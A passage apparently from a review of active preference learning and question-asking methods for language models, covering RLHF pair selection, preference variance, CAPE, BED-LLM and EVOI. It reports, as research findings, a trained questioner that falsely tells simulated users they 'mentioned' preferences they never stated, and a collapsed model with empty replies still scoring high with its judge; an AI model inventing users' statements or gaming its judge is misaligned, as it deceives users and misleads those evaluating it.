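With fewer than 20,000 choices, the information-directed method matched what the offline method achieved with 200,000. The two methods differ in both continual updating and how they select comparisons. Asghari and colleagues plot a learning curve for each method and describe both gains as enormous, but they don't quantify how much each contributes. Periodic and online training did much better than offline training, so some of the improvement comes from updating alone. But neither matched the information-directed method,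 as The Salt's newsletter review, *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, points out. The remaining gap is the best evidence for selection, and the test is fairly clean because online training and the information-directed method differ only in how they pick the pair and in the latter's more elaborate output layer, which did not help the other methods.

Earlier online methods, which update the model continually, improved for a while and then collapsed. The training signal for a reply is its predicted chance of winning a comparison minus one half. Adding a small positive constant to this signal prevented the collapse.

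The paper's headline figure of a 1,000-fold gain is a forecast. Asghari and colleagues fitted the curve

$$w(n)=1-0.5\,(n/a)^{-b}$$

to each method's win rate $w$ after $n$ choices, and extended both curves. They predict that a million choices with the new method would match a billion offline. This takes the offline curve 5,000 times beyond the 200,000 choices in the experiment, and a small error in the fitted $b$ would change the answer greatly. The tenfold gain is a measurement and deserves much more weight.

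### Random selection was hard to beat

A month later, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found almost no gain from selecting comparisons by a rule instead of at random. They trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters with online DPO, using 10,000 examples per task. One version used random pairs of the model's current replies. The other used a two-step rule in the style of Muldrew and colleagues, which kept the prompts on which the model's replies were least predictable, then took the pairs from those prompts with the largest difference in implicit reward.

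The researchers scored each trained model by how often a judge preferred its replies to those of the starting model. With the GPT-5 family as judges, random selection did better throughout. Some of the results were:

| Model and task | Judge | Random | Active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Gemma-2B, harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | 68.5% | 65.1% |
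| Qwen2.5-7B, general instructions | GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% |

With other judges, the two methods often performed equally well, and active selection sometimes did better, but not consistently. It also took 181 seconds per cycle of selecting and updating, compared with 9 for the other method. That delay is a serious drawback when another model supplies the labels almost for free, but a developer paying doctors to compare medical answers could easily accept an extra three minutes per cycle if active selection worked.

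Active selection seemed to stabilise the weaker Gemma-2B, but the evidence that it reduces collapses is tentative. On the harmlessness task, with the safety-trained judge Beaver, random selection cut the model's accuracy on general benchmarks by 9.6 percentage points on average, while active selection left it unchanged. However, each average covers only three runs, and the spread is about what one collapsed run would produce. Active selection also had collapses on the general-instruction task, where Llama-3.2-3B, trained with the weak judge DeBERTa, lost 9.4 points with active selection and gained 1.1 with random selection.

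The collapses also show that a model can have a high win rate and still give useless replies. In one Gemma-2B run, the model's replies shrank until all 16 in a sample were empty, yet its win rate under Beaver was still above 70%.

### Why the two results differ

The results conflict less than they seem to. Oh and colleagues updated the model continually in both versions, so their experiment measures only the effect of choosing which comparisons to collect. Their result should be compared with the difference between DeepMind's online and information-directed methods, not with the full tenfold saving.

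The selection rules also have little in common. DeepMind's rule selects for disagreement about which reply people would choose. The rule in *Random Is Hard to Beat* begins with how unpredictable the model's wording is, but a model can phrase an answer in many ways that people would like equally. Its next step uses implicit rewards, which are all zero when training begins because the trained model and the starting model are identical ($\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}} = 1$). The rule can rank pairs only after the model has changed, and then it favours those on which the model has already moved furthest. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one active rule.

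Melikidze and colleagues provide a better test of whether the rule or the separate reward model matters. They collected replies from 30 language models, used one ensemble to choose which two replies to judge for each prompt, and varied the rule. They then used each set of choices to train an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, a new reward model. The table shows the improvement over the starting model, on benchmark scores that run from 0 to 1:

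| Pair chosen | Language model trained with DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain outcome (infomax) | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two likely favourites (double Thompson sampling) | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Likely best against likely worst | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 0.120 | 0.339 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of at least 0.008 in the first column and 0.02 in the second as significant. Infomax, which resembles DeepMind's rule, was significantly worse than random for DPO and slightly better for the reward model, though that improvement fell just short of the threshold. This fits the DeepMind result, in which a separate reward model learned from the informative pairs and then trained the language model on many replies that nobody had judged. Asghari and colleagues also tried online training without a reward model, and it was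 not competitive.

The two rules in the bottom rows favor pairs with large gaps in quality, and they beat random selection in both columns. With DPO, training on 5,000 to 10,000 of their pairs worked better than training on 60,000 random ones. DPO makes the chosen reply more likely relative to the rejected one, so it benefits from pairs in which one reply is clearly better. It gains little from a pair of excellent replies, even if the choice between them reveals a lot about people's tastes.

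In the same study, one rule always paired a large Qwen model with a tiny one and assumed, without asking a judge, that the large model's reply was better. This rule scored 0.137 with DPO, higher than any other, but its reward model improved by only 0.100, the least of any rule. Good DPO scores can evidently come from imitating a stronger model, with no new information about what people want, so they may be an unreliable measure of elicitation.

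Choosing large gaps is not the whole explanation, because the rule in *Random Is Hard to Beat* also ended up choosing them. But that rule measured gaps with the model's implicit reward instead of a trained ensemble, and its candidates all came from one model, which offers far less variety than thirty models of very different ability.

Model size explains little, since the largest models in the three studies had 7, 8 and 9 billion parameters. Oh and colleagues suggest that strong pretraining leaves little for selection to add, but leave open whether this holds above 70 billion parameters. The amount of data is also an unlikely explanation, because Melikidze and colleagues saw large gains within 10,000 pairs. The choice of rule and the presence of a separate reward model seem to be better-supported explanations, but no study has varied them within DeepMind's online set-up.

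All three studies used models as judges. DeepMind's judge was a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on people's choices. It both made the choices used for training and scored the results. Its choices followed the logistic formula exactly, whereas human raters get tired, misread long replies and differ from one another, so the saving could be smaller with people.

### Choosing prompts

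Some prompts reveal little about people's preferences, whichever replies the developer picks to compare. For example, a model asked "Are you an AI assistant?" will give nearly the same reply every time. A prompt asking how to hack a computer is more informative, because the model may refuse or comply and people will care which it does.

Guo and colleagues measure this with preference variance. They generate several replies to a prompt, use a reward model to predict the winner of each pair, and calculate the variance of those probabilities. If every prediction is 50%, the variance is zero. If every prediction is 10% or 90%, it is 0.16, and the maximum is 0.25. They proved that the size of the DPO update from a prompt is at most

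$$C\cdot(\text{preference variance})^{1/3}$$

where $C$ depends on the model and the length of its replies. A prompt with no variance therefore teaches DPO nothing. The cube root makes the limit a loose one, since cutting the variance to an eighth only halves it. High variance also permits a large update without guaranteeing one.

In Guo and colleagues' experiments, training on the half of the prompts with the highest variance usually beat training on a random half, though sometimes by very little. On one benchmark that corrects for length, Llama 3.1 8B had a win rate of 36.2% with the high-variance half and 34.9% with a random half, while Mistral 7B had 31.2% and 31.0%. In another test, which used the labels supplied with the public dataset UltraFeedback, training on the 10% of prompts with the highest variance gave a win rate of 34.3% on the same benchmark, against 32.5% for the full set.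 Guo and colleagues call these labels human, but a language model produced them.

Preference variance measures how much one reward model's predictions differ *between pairs* of responses to the same prompt. It is easy to confuse with ensemble disagreement, which is how much several models' predictions differ *about one pair*. A prompt can have the highest possible preference variance even if the reward model is certain of its prediction for every pair. The measure therefore finds prompts on which a choice would change the language model, whether or not anyone needs to ask people for that choice.

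### What theory says about the best pairs

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, start from the aim of predicting the preferred reply in every pair. For each pair they estimate the gap in reward and a margin of error. If the whole interval lies on one side of zero, the winner is already clear and more answers would be wasted. Otherwise the score is

$$\text{remaining uncertainty}=\text{margin of error}-|\text{estimated gap}|$$

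Suppose there are three pairs:

| Pair | Estimated gap | Margin of error | Interval | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 to 3.5 | −0.5 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.4 to 0.8 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.1 | −0.1 to 0.1 | 0.1 |

Classical experimental design would select A, which has the widest interval, although its winner is known. Uncertainty sampling would select C, which is closest to a tie. Zhao and Jun's rule selects B.

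The new rule can need far fewer answers than the widest-interval rule. Suppose there are $d$ unrelated pairs, one with a gap of $\varepsilon$ and the rest with a gap of 1. The widest-interval rule needs a number of answers proportional to $d/\varepsilon^2$, and the new rule needs a number proportional to $d+1/\varepsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is 10,000 answers against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. For a related but more complicated algorithm, the main term in the number of answers has been proved to be within a constant factor of the best any method could achieve, though that constant grows quickly when some preferences are very one-sided.

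Zhao and Jun tested the simpler rule on Anthropic's recorded human choices about helpful and harmless replies. It led to more accurate predictions of held-out choices than five other methods, including random selection. Such evidence from real people's answers is rare, but the test covered only a small reward model on top of a frozen language model. Zhao and Jun did not establish how much a better reward model of this kind would improve a trained assistant.

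Their aim also treats every pair as equally important. In the example, about half of the 200 answers go to the one near-tie, where the wrong reply is worse by only 0.1. A developer who cared about the quality of replies would usually stop collecting answers sooner. This is the same difference as the one between information gain and EVOI, and it helps explain why a theory can favour close calls while experiments favour large gaps.

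Other theoretical work has the language model itself generate replies that would be informative to compare. Many such methods use optimism, which means treating a reply of uncertain quality as if it might be very good. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, show how this can fail when people compare pairs of replies. Suppose the first of three possible replies is best and the other two are equally bad. One existing method measures its uncertainty about each reply against a fixed reference, which in this example is the first reply. If the first reply doesn't come up early on, the method treats the other two as potentially very good because nobody has compared them with it. It then keeps generating those two and collecting comparisons between them, which provide no information about the first.

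Li and Yan proved that this can continue for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the range of rewards divided by the penalty weight. With a range of 1 and a weight of 0.1, the method has at least a 16% chance of staying stuck for about 11,000 rounds. To fix this, they compare a reply from the current model with one from the previous version, so that the comparison addresses the uncertainty that prompted it. Their guarantee covers a simplified setting with no prompts and a fixed list of replies.

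A wide range of rewards makes them harder to learn because lopsided comparisons provide little information. With a reward gap of 10, the worse reply wins about once in 22,000 comparisons, so raters' choices barely distinguish a gap of 10 from a gap of 8. Questions with objectively correct answers often produce such gaps. *Avoiding exp(R) Scaling in RLHF Through Preference-Based Exploration* (2025) presents the first online method for which the amount of data required grows only polynomially with the range.

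Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, instead keep track of what past comparisons have covered. They represent the difference between two replies as a list of numbers $\psi$, and add up past differences in a matrix $V$. Training then includes a bonus proportional to

$$\sqrt{\psi^\top V^{-1}\psi}$$

which is large when few earlier comparisons differed in the same way. In one dimension, with $\psi=1$ and $V$ starting at 1, the bonus falls from 1 to 0.1 after 99 comparisons.

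After three rounds of training, an 8-billion-parameter model won 74.1% of comparisons on prompts like those in training, compared with 72.5% when trained with ordinary online DPO. The gain was larger in programming, where code tests replaced the judge. The model solved 62.5% of easy problems, compared with 57.6% with DPO, and 18.8% of medium ones, compared with 14.5%.

The theorem behind the method is weaker than it looks, because its bound for diverse comparisons is never lower than its general bound. Zhang and colleagues give a worst-case regret from exploration proportional to $d\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ rounds in $d$ dimensions, and $\sqrt{dT/\gamma}$ when the comparisons have diversity $\gamma$. They also assume that $\psi$ has length at most 1, so $\gamma$ can be at most $1/d$. The two bounds are equal at that limit, and the second is higher for any smaller $\gamma$, so the case for the method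 depends on its experiments.

### What pooled choices hide

Nearly all of this work assumes that one true reward function underlies everyone's choices. Zhao and Jun mention an earlier method that allows for raters with different levels of expertise, but expertise only affects how often a rater gets the right answer, so the method does not cover raters who want different things.

Suppose 60% of raters want simple steps in reply to the question about back pain, 40% want technical detail, and each picks the style they prefer 90% of the time. The simple reply then wins 58% of comparisons. A reward model fitted to those choices scores the simple reply higher by ln(0.58/0.42), or 0.32. Each rater's own preference corresponds to a gap of 2.2 in one direction or the other, so the pooled model describes a mild preference that no rater has.

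Training can then turn a narrow majority preference into a near-universal style. The best model under the RLHF objective multiplies the starting probability of each reply by $e^{r/\lambda}$. If the starting model wrote both styles equally often and $\lambda$ is 0.1, the trained model writes the simple reply 96% of the time, so the 40% of people who wanted detail almost never get it unless they ask.

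Collecting more data will not reveal the problem, because it only makes the estimate of 58% more precise. Every member of an ensemble will eventually predict 58%, and a rule that looks for disagreement between models will score the pair as uninformative. Yet asking one particular user the same question would still give an assistant 0.51 bits of information, the same amount the film service got from "funnier or tenser?" To discover this, a developer has to record who made each choice and ask the same person more than once.

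## Letting a language model ask the questions

Most systems described so far choose from questions a designer laid out in advance, such as pairs of films or a list of criteria for replies. A language model can write its own questions, so it can ask about things the designer never listed. Someone who says they enjoy articles about tennis may want tournament reports or help with their serve, and a language model can ask which.

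### Prompting a model to interview the user

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) named this approach generative active task elicitation, or GATE, in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*. They gave GPT-4 a description of the subject and the conversation so far, and told it to write a question that was informative but easy to answer. The procedure did not calculate how informative each question was. The exchange lasted five minutes, and the user replied in as much detail as they liked. GPT-4 then read the transcript and a new case, such as an article, and estimated the probability that the user would say yes to it.

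GATE has three versions. In the first, GPT-4 invents examples for the user to judge, such as an article about fusion cuisine. In the second, it asks yes-or-no questions, such as whether the user enjoys reading about health and wellness. In the third, it asks open questions, such as what hobbies the user has and why they enjoy them.

The researchers preregistered experiments with 388 people in three domains. The model had to predict which online articles a person would want to read, when they thought it ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses they thought a form should accept. Each combination of method and domain had 20 to 30 participants. For comparison, some participants wrote a short paragraph describing their preferences. In the article domain, others labelled existing news articles, which a program picked at random or to cover a variety of topics.

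The researchers scored each method by how much it raised the probability that GPT-4 gave to the user's real answers, compared with its guesses before any interaction. All three kinds of question raised this probability in every domain, although for email addresses only the invented examples did so significantly. GATE did better than a written paragraph in six of ten comparisons of the final score, and in seven of ten when the researchers also counted how quickly the score rose. Yes-or-no questions did better than the paragraph in every comparison, but the study was too small to establish this for the moral questions. For articles, GATE was significantly better than labelling, and open questions did particularly well.

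Participants also rated how mentally demanding the task was, from 1 to 7. They generally found answering GPT-4's questions no harder than writing a paragraph, and often easier, especially when they only had to judge an example or say yes or no.

In the email task, GPT-4 predicted people's judgements slightly worse after reading their written descriptions than with no information about them. This could be noise, but some people described rules they didn't follow. One wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one that ended in ".edu". Asking about a concrete example can reveal such a mismatch before the system relies on the stated rule.

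Li, Tamkin and colleagues also checked whether the questioning changed what people wanted. They compared the final judgements of people GPT-4 had questioned with those of people who had only written a paragraph, and saw no shift. The groups were small, so the researchers could have missed a modest effect.

### When asking makes the reply worse

In GATE, the language model had five minutes to question each person and then only had to predict yes-or-no answers. An assistant has a harder task, because it must decide how much to ask and then write a reply that uses the answers. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models on this task, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

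Researchers took ten existing sets of problems, ranging from competition mathematics to social reasoning, and paired each problem with ten invented users, for 10,000 pairings in all. Each user had hidden, weighted preferences for how the answer was explained. For example, a worried patient might put most weight on plain language and some on empathy. A language model played the user, answering questions truthfully but volunteering nothing.

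Each model wrote three replies. It wrote one with no information about the user, one after asking up to five questions, and one with the full profile in front of it. A judge model graded how well a reply met each preference, on a scale up to 5, and the alignment score was the weighted average of the grades. The researchers then placed the reply that followed questioning on a scale between the other two:

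$$\text{normalised score}=100\times\frac{\text{after questions}-\text{generic}}{\text{full profile}-\text{generic}}$$

If the generic reply scores 3.0, the reply after questioning 2.8 and the reply with the full profile 4.0, the normalised score is −20, which means the user would have been better off if the assistant had asked nothing.

Of the 210 combinations of model and problem set, 61 (29%) had a negative score. Bose and colleagues describe this as 29% of elicitation attempts, but each combination summarises many conversations, so the share of individual conversations that went wrong could be higher or lower. The best combination, Gemini 2.0 Flash on competition mathematics, scored 40, which is less than halfway from a generic reply to one written with full knowledge of the user. The worst, o3 on logic problems, scored −50.

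Part of the explanation is that the models stopped asking questions too early. They asked an average of about 1.5 questions out of a possible five, and those that asked more tended to do better (a correlation of 0.445). But when the researchers fixed the number of questions at two, four or eight, asking more improved alignment on social reasoning but worsened it on mathematics and science.

The models also had trouble using information about the user. They solved 65.2% of problems with no such information, 61.8% with the full profile and 60.1% after asking questions, so two thirds of the drop occurred when they had no need to ask anything. Li, Bose and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that reinforcement learning on mathematics has made models rely on a few well-practised methods, so they do worse when a user wants, for example, an explanation without calculus. The models date from 2025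 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

A simple prompt also leaves the judgment of what is worth finding out to the model, and models differ widely in that judgment. De Lima and Yang (2026), in *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, had 11 open-weight models score the same statements on whether each was worth pursuing for a given purpose. For most pairs of models, the scores correlated at only 0.2 to 0.6. They then simulated 100-step interviews about controversial topics, changing only the model that scored the possible next steps. The number of topics covered ranged from 23 to 45, depending on the model.

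Most of these models did not avoid repetition unless the prompt mentioned it. When statements closely resembled something the respondent had already confirmed, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters gave them an average score of 0.90 without seeing the earlier conversation and 0.89 when it could see it. After the researchers added to the prompt that repeated information was less valuable, seeing the conversation lowered the score from 0.82 to 0.26. The same instruction had no such effect on a Qwen model half the size. In these simulations, a coin toss determined whether the respondent confirmed each view, and no model had to phrase a question, so the results show what models would pursue but not how people would respond.

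### Keeping the belief outside the language model

One remedy is to take the choice of questions away from the language model. Bose and colleagues do this with CAPE (Cold-start Adaptive Preference Elicitation), which works in five steps:

1. Before any new user arrives, CAPE learns from complete profiles of other people. For each criterion, such as humour or formal definitions, it fits a linear regression that predicts how much someone wants it from their other preferences. Each task has 15 criteria, so a regression has 28 inputs: for each of the other 14, whether the user has answered yet and what they said.
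2. For a new user, it starts from what people in general want.
3. It scores every criterion it hasn't asked about, by information gain or by uncertainty, and asks about one of the highest-scoring ones. The user gives a rating from 1 to 5 or expresses no strong preference.
4. It feeds the answer into the regressions, which changes the predictions for all the remaining criteria, and returns to step 3.
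5. After five questions it predicts the whole profile, including the ten criteria it never asked about, and gives this to a language model along with the user's original request.

The last step depends on the correlations from the first. In the earlier example, an assistant has equal numbers of novices and experts, and 90% of novices and 30% of experts want worked examples. Suppose also that 80% of novices and 20% of experts want plain language. Before the assistant asks anything, the chance that a user wants plain language is 50%. If the user asks for worked examples, the chance that they are a novice rises to 75%, and the chance that they want plain language rises to 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2, or 65%. CAPE's regressions make the same kind of inference without sorting people into groups.

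Bose and colleagues tested CAPE on four of the PrefDisco problem sets with simulated users. GPT-4.1 wrote the final reply for every method. On their scale, 0 is a generic reply and 100 is a reply written with the user's true profile:

| Method | Medicine | Mathematics | Social reasoning | Common sense | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted to ask | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 | 25.3 |
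| Llama 3.1 8B, trained by reinforcement learning | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 | 68.5 |
| Average preferences, no questions | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 | 75.5 |
| CAPE | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 | 80.8 |

The paper emphasises the gap between CAPE's score of 80.8 and reinforcement learning's 68.5. The baseline in the third row asks no questions and assumes that the user wants what people want on average. It scores 75.5, so CAPE's five questions add only about five points. This comparison matters more for anyone deciding whether to ask questions at all. Most of CAPE's advantage over the prompted model comes from data about other people, which the prompted model didn't have.

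CAPE also needed far fewer questions than the model trained with reinforcement learning to reach a given score: 2.5 times fewer in mathematics, seven times fewer in medicine and over 15 times fewer on the other two sets. On those two sets, the trained model scored well below the no-questions average, and even after 15 questions it hadn't matched CAPE's score after one. CAPE was already ahead before it asked anything, so the largest savings may not come only from better questions. The trained model beat the average only in mathematics, so the 2.5-fold saving there is the fairest measure of better questioning.

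Choosing the questions adaptively saved only about one question in six. Random questions scored about 0.01 lower than the best rule on the judge's raw 1-to-5 scale. Information gain, the rule that the paper's title and summary suggest, was chosen on validation data for only one of the four sets. Variants of uncertainty sampling did better on the other three.

CAPE has about 12,000 parameters, compared with 8 billion for the language models it beat, and it can work with any model that writes the reply. Its weakness is that users have no way to express a preference outside its fixed list of criteria. Bose and colleagues leave free-form questions and the discovery of new criteria for later work.

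### Taking the belief from the language model's own predictions

A new service may have no profiles to learn from, but a language model already contains a good deal of knowledge about films, products and people. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) turns that knowledge into an explicit belief.

At each turn, the method prompts the model for a varied batch of hypotheses about the user or the hidden object. It checks each hypothesis against every earlier answer and discards any that would have made one of those answers too unlikely. It treats the remaining hypotheses as equally probable. The model then proposes several multiple-choice questions. For each pairing of hypothesis and question, the method takes the model's probability for each possible answer. It uses these probabilities to calculate each question's information gain, then asks the question with the highest gain.

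If a model is playing 20 Questions and the hidden object is a celebrity, asking whether the person is European might gain 0.80 bits of information. Asking whether they prefer thrash metal to death metal might gain only 0.01, because the model could hardly predict the answer even given the celebrity's name.

A designer can use a language model to estimate either the probability of each answer given a hypothesis or the probability of each hypothesis given an answer. Bayes' rule would make the two approaches agree in a consistent probability model, but they don't agree in a language model. Choudhury and colleagues use the first approach because a multiple-choice question has only a few possible answers, while there are countless ways to describe someone's taste in films.

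Their tests on 20 Questions included versions with one part changed. These are the success rates for GPT-4o, with 100 hidden objects in each category:

| Method | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt the model to ask | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| Prompt it to reason before asking | 62% | 63% | 49% |
| BED-LLM | 93% | 86% | 64% |
| BED-LLM, scoring only how unpredictable the answer is | 88% | 64% | 49% |
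| BED-LLM, with the model picking the question by its own judgement | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| BED-LLM, without checking hypotheses against earlier answers | 25% | 52% | 19% |

The most surprising result is in the last row, where GPT-4o without the check did worse on animals and things than when it chose its questions freely. The model kept proposing hypotheses that contradicted earlier answers, so the method calculated information gain for a wrong belief. The row above shows that a model can propose a good question and still fail to identify it as the best one.

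Choudhury and colleagues then applied the method to films. Each simulated user had a paragraph describing their tastes, and the questioner could ask five multiple-choice questions before recommending ten films. Across 200 users, BED-LLM's recommendations earned higher ratings than those of a prompted model, even when a different language model played the user. Scoring questions only by how unpredictable the answer was gave no improvement over prompting, because of the weakness of uncertainty sampling described earlier.

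The problem is easier for a shop with a fixed catalogue, because the products can serve as the hypotheses. Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, built a small shopping assistant this way. A language model proposes questions and estimates how likely a buyer of each product, such as a brand of shampoo, would be to give each answer. The assistant then uses Bayesian updating to revise the probability of each product after the customer answers. It found the customer's preferred product more often than prompted models did, including one that reasoned before each question. The researchers present it as a proof of concept.

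All of this relies on the language model having a realistic idea of how different people answer. If it wrongly assumes that people who like slow films dislike comedies, it will discard the right hypotheses while growing more confident. The method is also slow, since every turn requires many calls to the model. In *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026) found that it took 25 to 36 times as long as simply prompting the same model. In their own implementation with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it also did worse than prompting on animals, whereas Choudhury and colleagues had found no setting in which it did worse. The benefit may depend on implementation details.

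### Training the model to ask

Developers can avoid the slow calculation by training the model to ask good questions. *STaR-GATE* (2024), an early example, has a language model hold practice conversations and then fine-tunes it on the questions that made a good final reply more likely. Li, Chang and Garcia (2026) object in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* that when the training signal comes from a language model, the questions the trained model learns to imitate may not be close to the best ones.

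Reinforcement learning with a reward only at the end doesn't identify which questions earned the reward, as described earlier. The model that Bose and colleagues trained this way tended to repeat the same questions across users. On one medical problem, it asked eight users with entirely different preferences the same first three questions, about hands-on verification, storytelling and error prevention.

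In a second version of this training, the model asked its questions in ordinary language, and the simulated user was more cooperative, adding a sentence or two to each answer. The model learned to open its questions with "You mentioned" and then attribute to the user a preference the user had never expressed. In one conversation, the simulated user was an instrument maker from Kraków who wanted symptoms grouped into patterns and time to absorb them. The model told him he had mentioned liking auditory repetition and collaborative problem solving. The simulated user went along with this, so training did not penalize the model for inventing these preferences. After five questions, the model had discovered neither of his real ones.

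A real user might correct the assistant's false account of what they had said, or might accept it and get a reply based on it. The score of 68.5 comes from the first version of the training, in which users gave only minimal answers, so this failure does not explain why reinforcement learning did worse than CAPE. It does show that the quality of the simulated user limits the quality of the training signal.

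#### Rewarding each question

Hartmann and colleagues give the model a reward for every question as well as for the outcome. They train it on 20 Questions with reinforcement learning, using the same calculation of information gain as BED-LLM. The reward for a question has two parts:

$$R=\text{gain of this question}+\frac{r_1+0.9\,r_2+0.81\,r_3}{2.71}$$

The information gain ranges from 0 to 1 bit. Each $r$ is the reward for this question or one of the next two: +5 for a correct guess and −1 for any other question. Suppose a question gains 0.8 bits. If the model guesses the object two questions later, the second part is (−1 − 0.9 + 4.05) / 2.71, or 0.79, and the total is 1.59. If it doesn't guess the object by then, the second part is −1 and the total is −0.2. An informative question therefore earns credit even if the model loses the game. The model trains without the information-gain part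 for the first half of training, because it otherwise rarely risked a guess.

A 7-billion-parameter model more than doubled its success rate on categories it had not seen in training, and ran as fast as before. A 14-billion-parameter model improved much less, by 4.2 percentage points on animals and 1.8 on plants. Hartmann and colleagues did not separate the effects of the two parts of the reward, so the experiment can't show how much the information gain contributed.

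#### Imitating a Bayesian questioner

Li, Chang and Garcia start with a small conventional program that keeps an explicit belief about the user's preferences and chooses its questions by information gain. They record the program over thousands of practice episodes, then train Llama 3.1 8B to imitate it.

In one of the three tasks, film recommendation, a simulated user has hidden weights on eight attributes of films. The questioner can ask for ten comparisons between films the user has seen, then has to recommend one of 40 the user hasn't. The score depends on where the recommended film comes in the user's ranking, so a random choice averages about 50. Training raised the Llama model's score from 50.4 to 90.0. The program it imitated scored 92.9, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best language model the benchmark's creators had reported, scored 84.3.

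The model picked the user's favourite film far more often when it learned to imitate the program's beliefs as well as its questions and final recommendations. A version trained only on the questions and recommendations picked the favourite 8.5% of the time. Another version also learned to write out the program's current estimate of the eight weights at every turn and, before recommending, its predicted utility for each of the 40 films. That version picked the favourite 34.5% of the time, compared with 3.2% for the untrained model and 41.0% for the program.

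The researchers swapped parts of the first version to find out why it failed. When they gave the model the program's questions and answers and asked only for a recommendation, it did hardly any better. But they recovered much of the program's success when they applied an ideal calculation to the answers the model had collected. The model had learned to ask reasonable questions but couldn't work out what the answers implied.

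It also mattered which questioner the models were trained to imitate. Models trained on information-gain questions picked the favourite film 17 percentage points more often than models trained on random ones, a much larger effect than the choice of rule had in CAPE. Here no population data fills in the missing preferences, so all the information has to come from the answers. Models trained to imitate a 70-billion-parameter language model asked well-formed questions but almost never succeeded.

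A model that learns from another program can also get stuck in situations that program never encountered. In a word-guessing task, the model kept a written list of the words still possible. In about 2% of games, it dropped the correct word and then repeated one wrong guess until its turns ran out. The program it learned from never made that mistake, so the training examples didn't show how to recover.

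#### Whether the skill transfers

Li, Chang and Garcia trained models on two of their three tasks and tested them on the third, holding out each task in turn. None of the trained models beat the untrained model by more than the margin of error, and one did worse. The models had learned procedures specific to their training tasks rather than a general skill at asking questions.

Hartmann and colleagues are more optimistic. They had the models trained on 20 Questions play a doctor who questions a patient before answering a multiple-choice medical question. Accuracy rose from 46.7% to 47.6% for the smaller model and from 54.1% to 54.2% for the larger one. They describe the smaller model as transferring well, but a gain of 0.9 percentage points is weak support for that. The clearest change was in how often the smaller model committed to a wrong answer, which fell from 36.1% of cases to 33.4%.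 The larger model's rate rose slightly.

Other results are more encouraging. Hartmann and colleagues cite a method that rewards each question for raising the probability the model gives to the correct target. Its gains carried over to customer service and personalisation. Li, Chang and Garcia cite work by Qiu and colleagues in which models that learned to imitate a Bayesian program's predictions transferred the skill to new recommendation and shopping tasks. But those models only had to interpret answers, not choose questions. Updating a belief may generalise more easily than choosing a question, but nobody has compared the two directly.

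### Matching the method to the setting

The choice of method depends first on what data the service already has about other users. If it has thousands of complete profiles and its tasks use a stable set of criteria, as a mathematics tutor's do, CAPE is the best-supported choice. It takes little compute, and its designers can inspect what it has learned. Since average preferences did so well on their own, such a service should try them before asking its users anything.

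A method like BED-LLM makes more sense when there are no profiles, a delay is acceptable, and a good answer is worth the cost, as when helping someone choose a car. The method suits questions with a few clear answers, on subjects the language model knows well. When the options come from a fixed catalogue, the shopping assistant's approach is simpler and gives the model less opportunity to invent hypotheses.

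Training is worthwhile for one well-defined task that the service performs very often, because the heavy computation happens only once. A new task probably requires retraining. Imitation needs a task that a conventional program can handle, with a known set of hypotheses and a known probability for each answer. A designer who has such a program could also run it directly and let the language model phrase the questions, so imitation makes the most sense when the service needs a single model to do everything. Reinforcement learning doesn't need the program, but any weakness in its simulated users may carry over into the trained model's behavior.

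Some conversations, such as an oral history interview or a first conversation with a job candidate, have no fixed set of hypotheses and no particular decision at the end. De Lima and Yang point out that information gain is a poor guide here. Asking a candidate whether they would relocate and asking whether they prefer coffee to tea can each yield one bit, but only the first helps a recruiter. EVOI would distinguish the two if the recruiter could specify the decision in advance. But a recruiter who learns unexpectedly that the candidate once worked at NASA will want to hear more, and no list of criteria would have included that. GATE-style prompting remains the practical option for such interviews, with an instruction to avoid repetition and a trial of several models to see what each one follows up on.

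## Deciding whether to ask, act or stop

The standard rule is to keep asking questions while the expected value of information (EVOI) of the best question exceeds its cost, and then to act. *Value of Information* (2026) and *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) apply this rule to language models. The second reports that the rule achieved better results with fewer questions than prompting or information gain did.

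### Whether to ask a second time

Suppose each question costs the film service's user 0.5, in the same units as the utility of a film. "Funnier or tenser?" has an EVOI of 2.20, so the service should ask it. The service could then ask again, in case the first answer was a slip. If slips are independent, the second question has these values:

| First answer | Value of recommending now | Average value after asking again | EVOI of asking again |
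|---|---|---|---|
| Funnier | 9.448 | 9.479 | 0.03 |
| Tenser | 8.857 | 9.243 | 0.39 |

After "funnier", for example, there is an 84% chance that the user will say "funnier" again, which would make the comedy worth 9.93. If the user says "tenser" instead, the two answers cancel out and the comedy-thriller is again the best choice, worth 7. The second question is worth more after "tenser" because the service is less sure of that answer.

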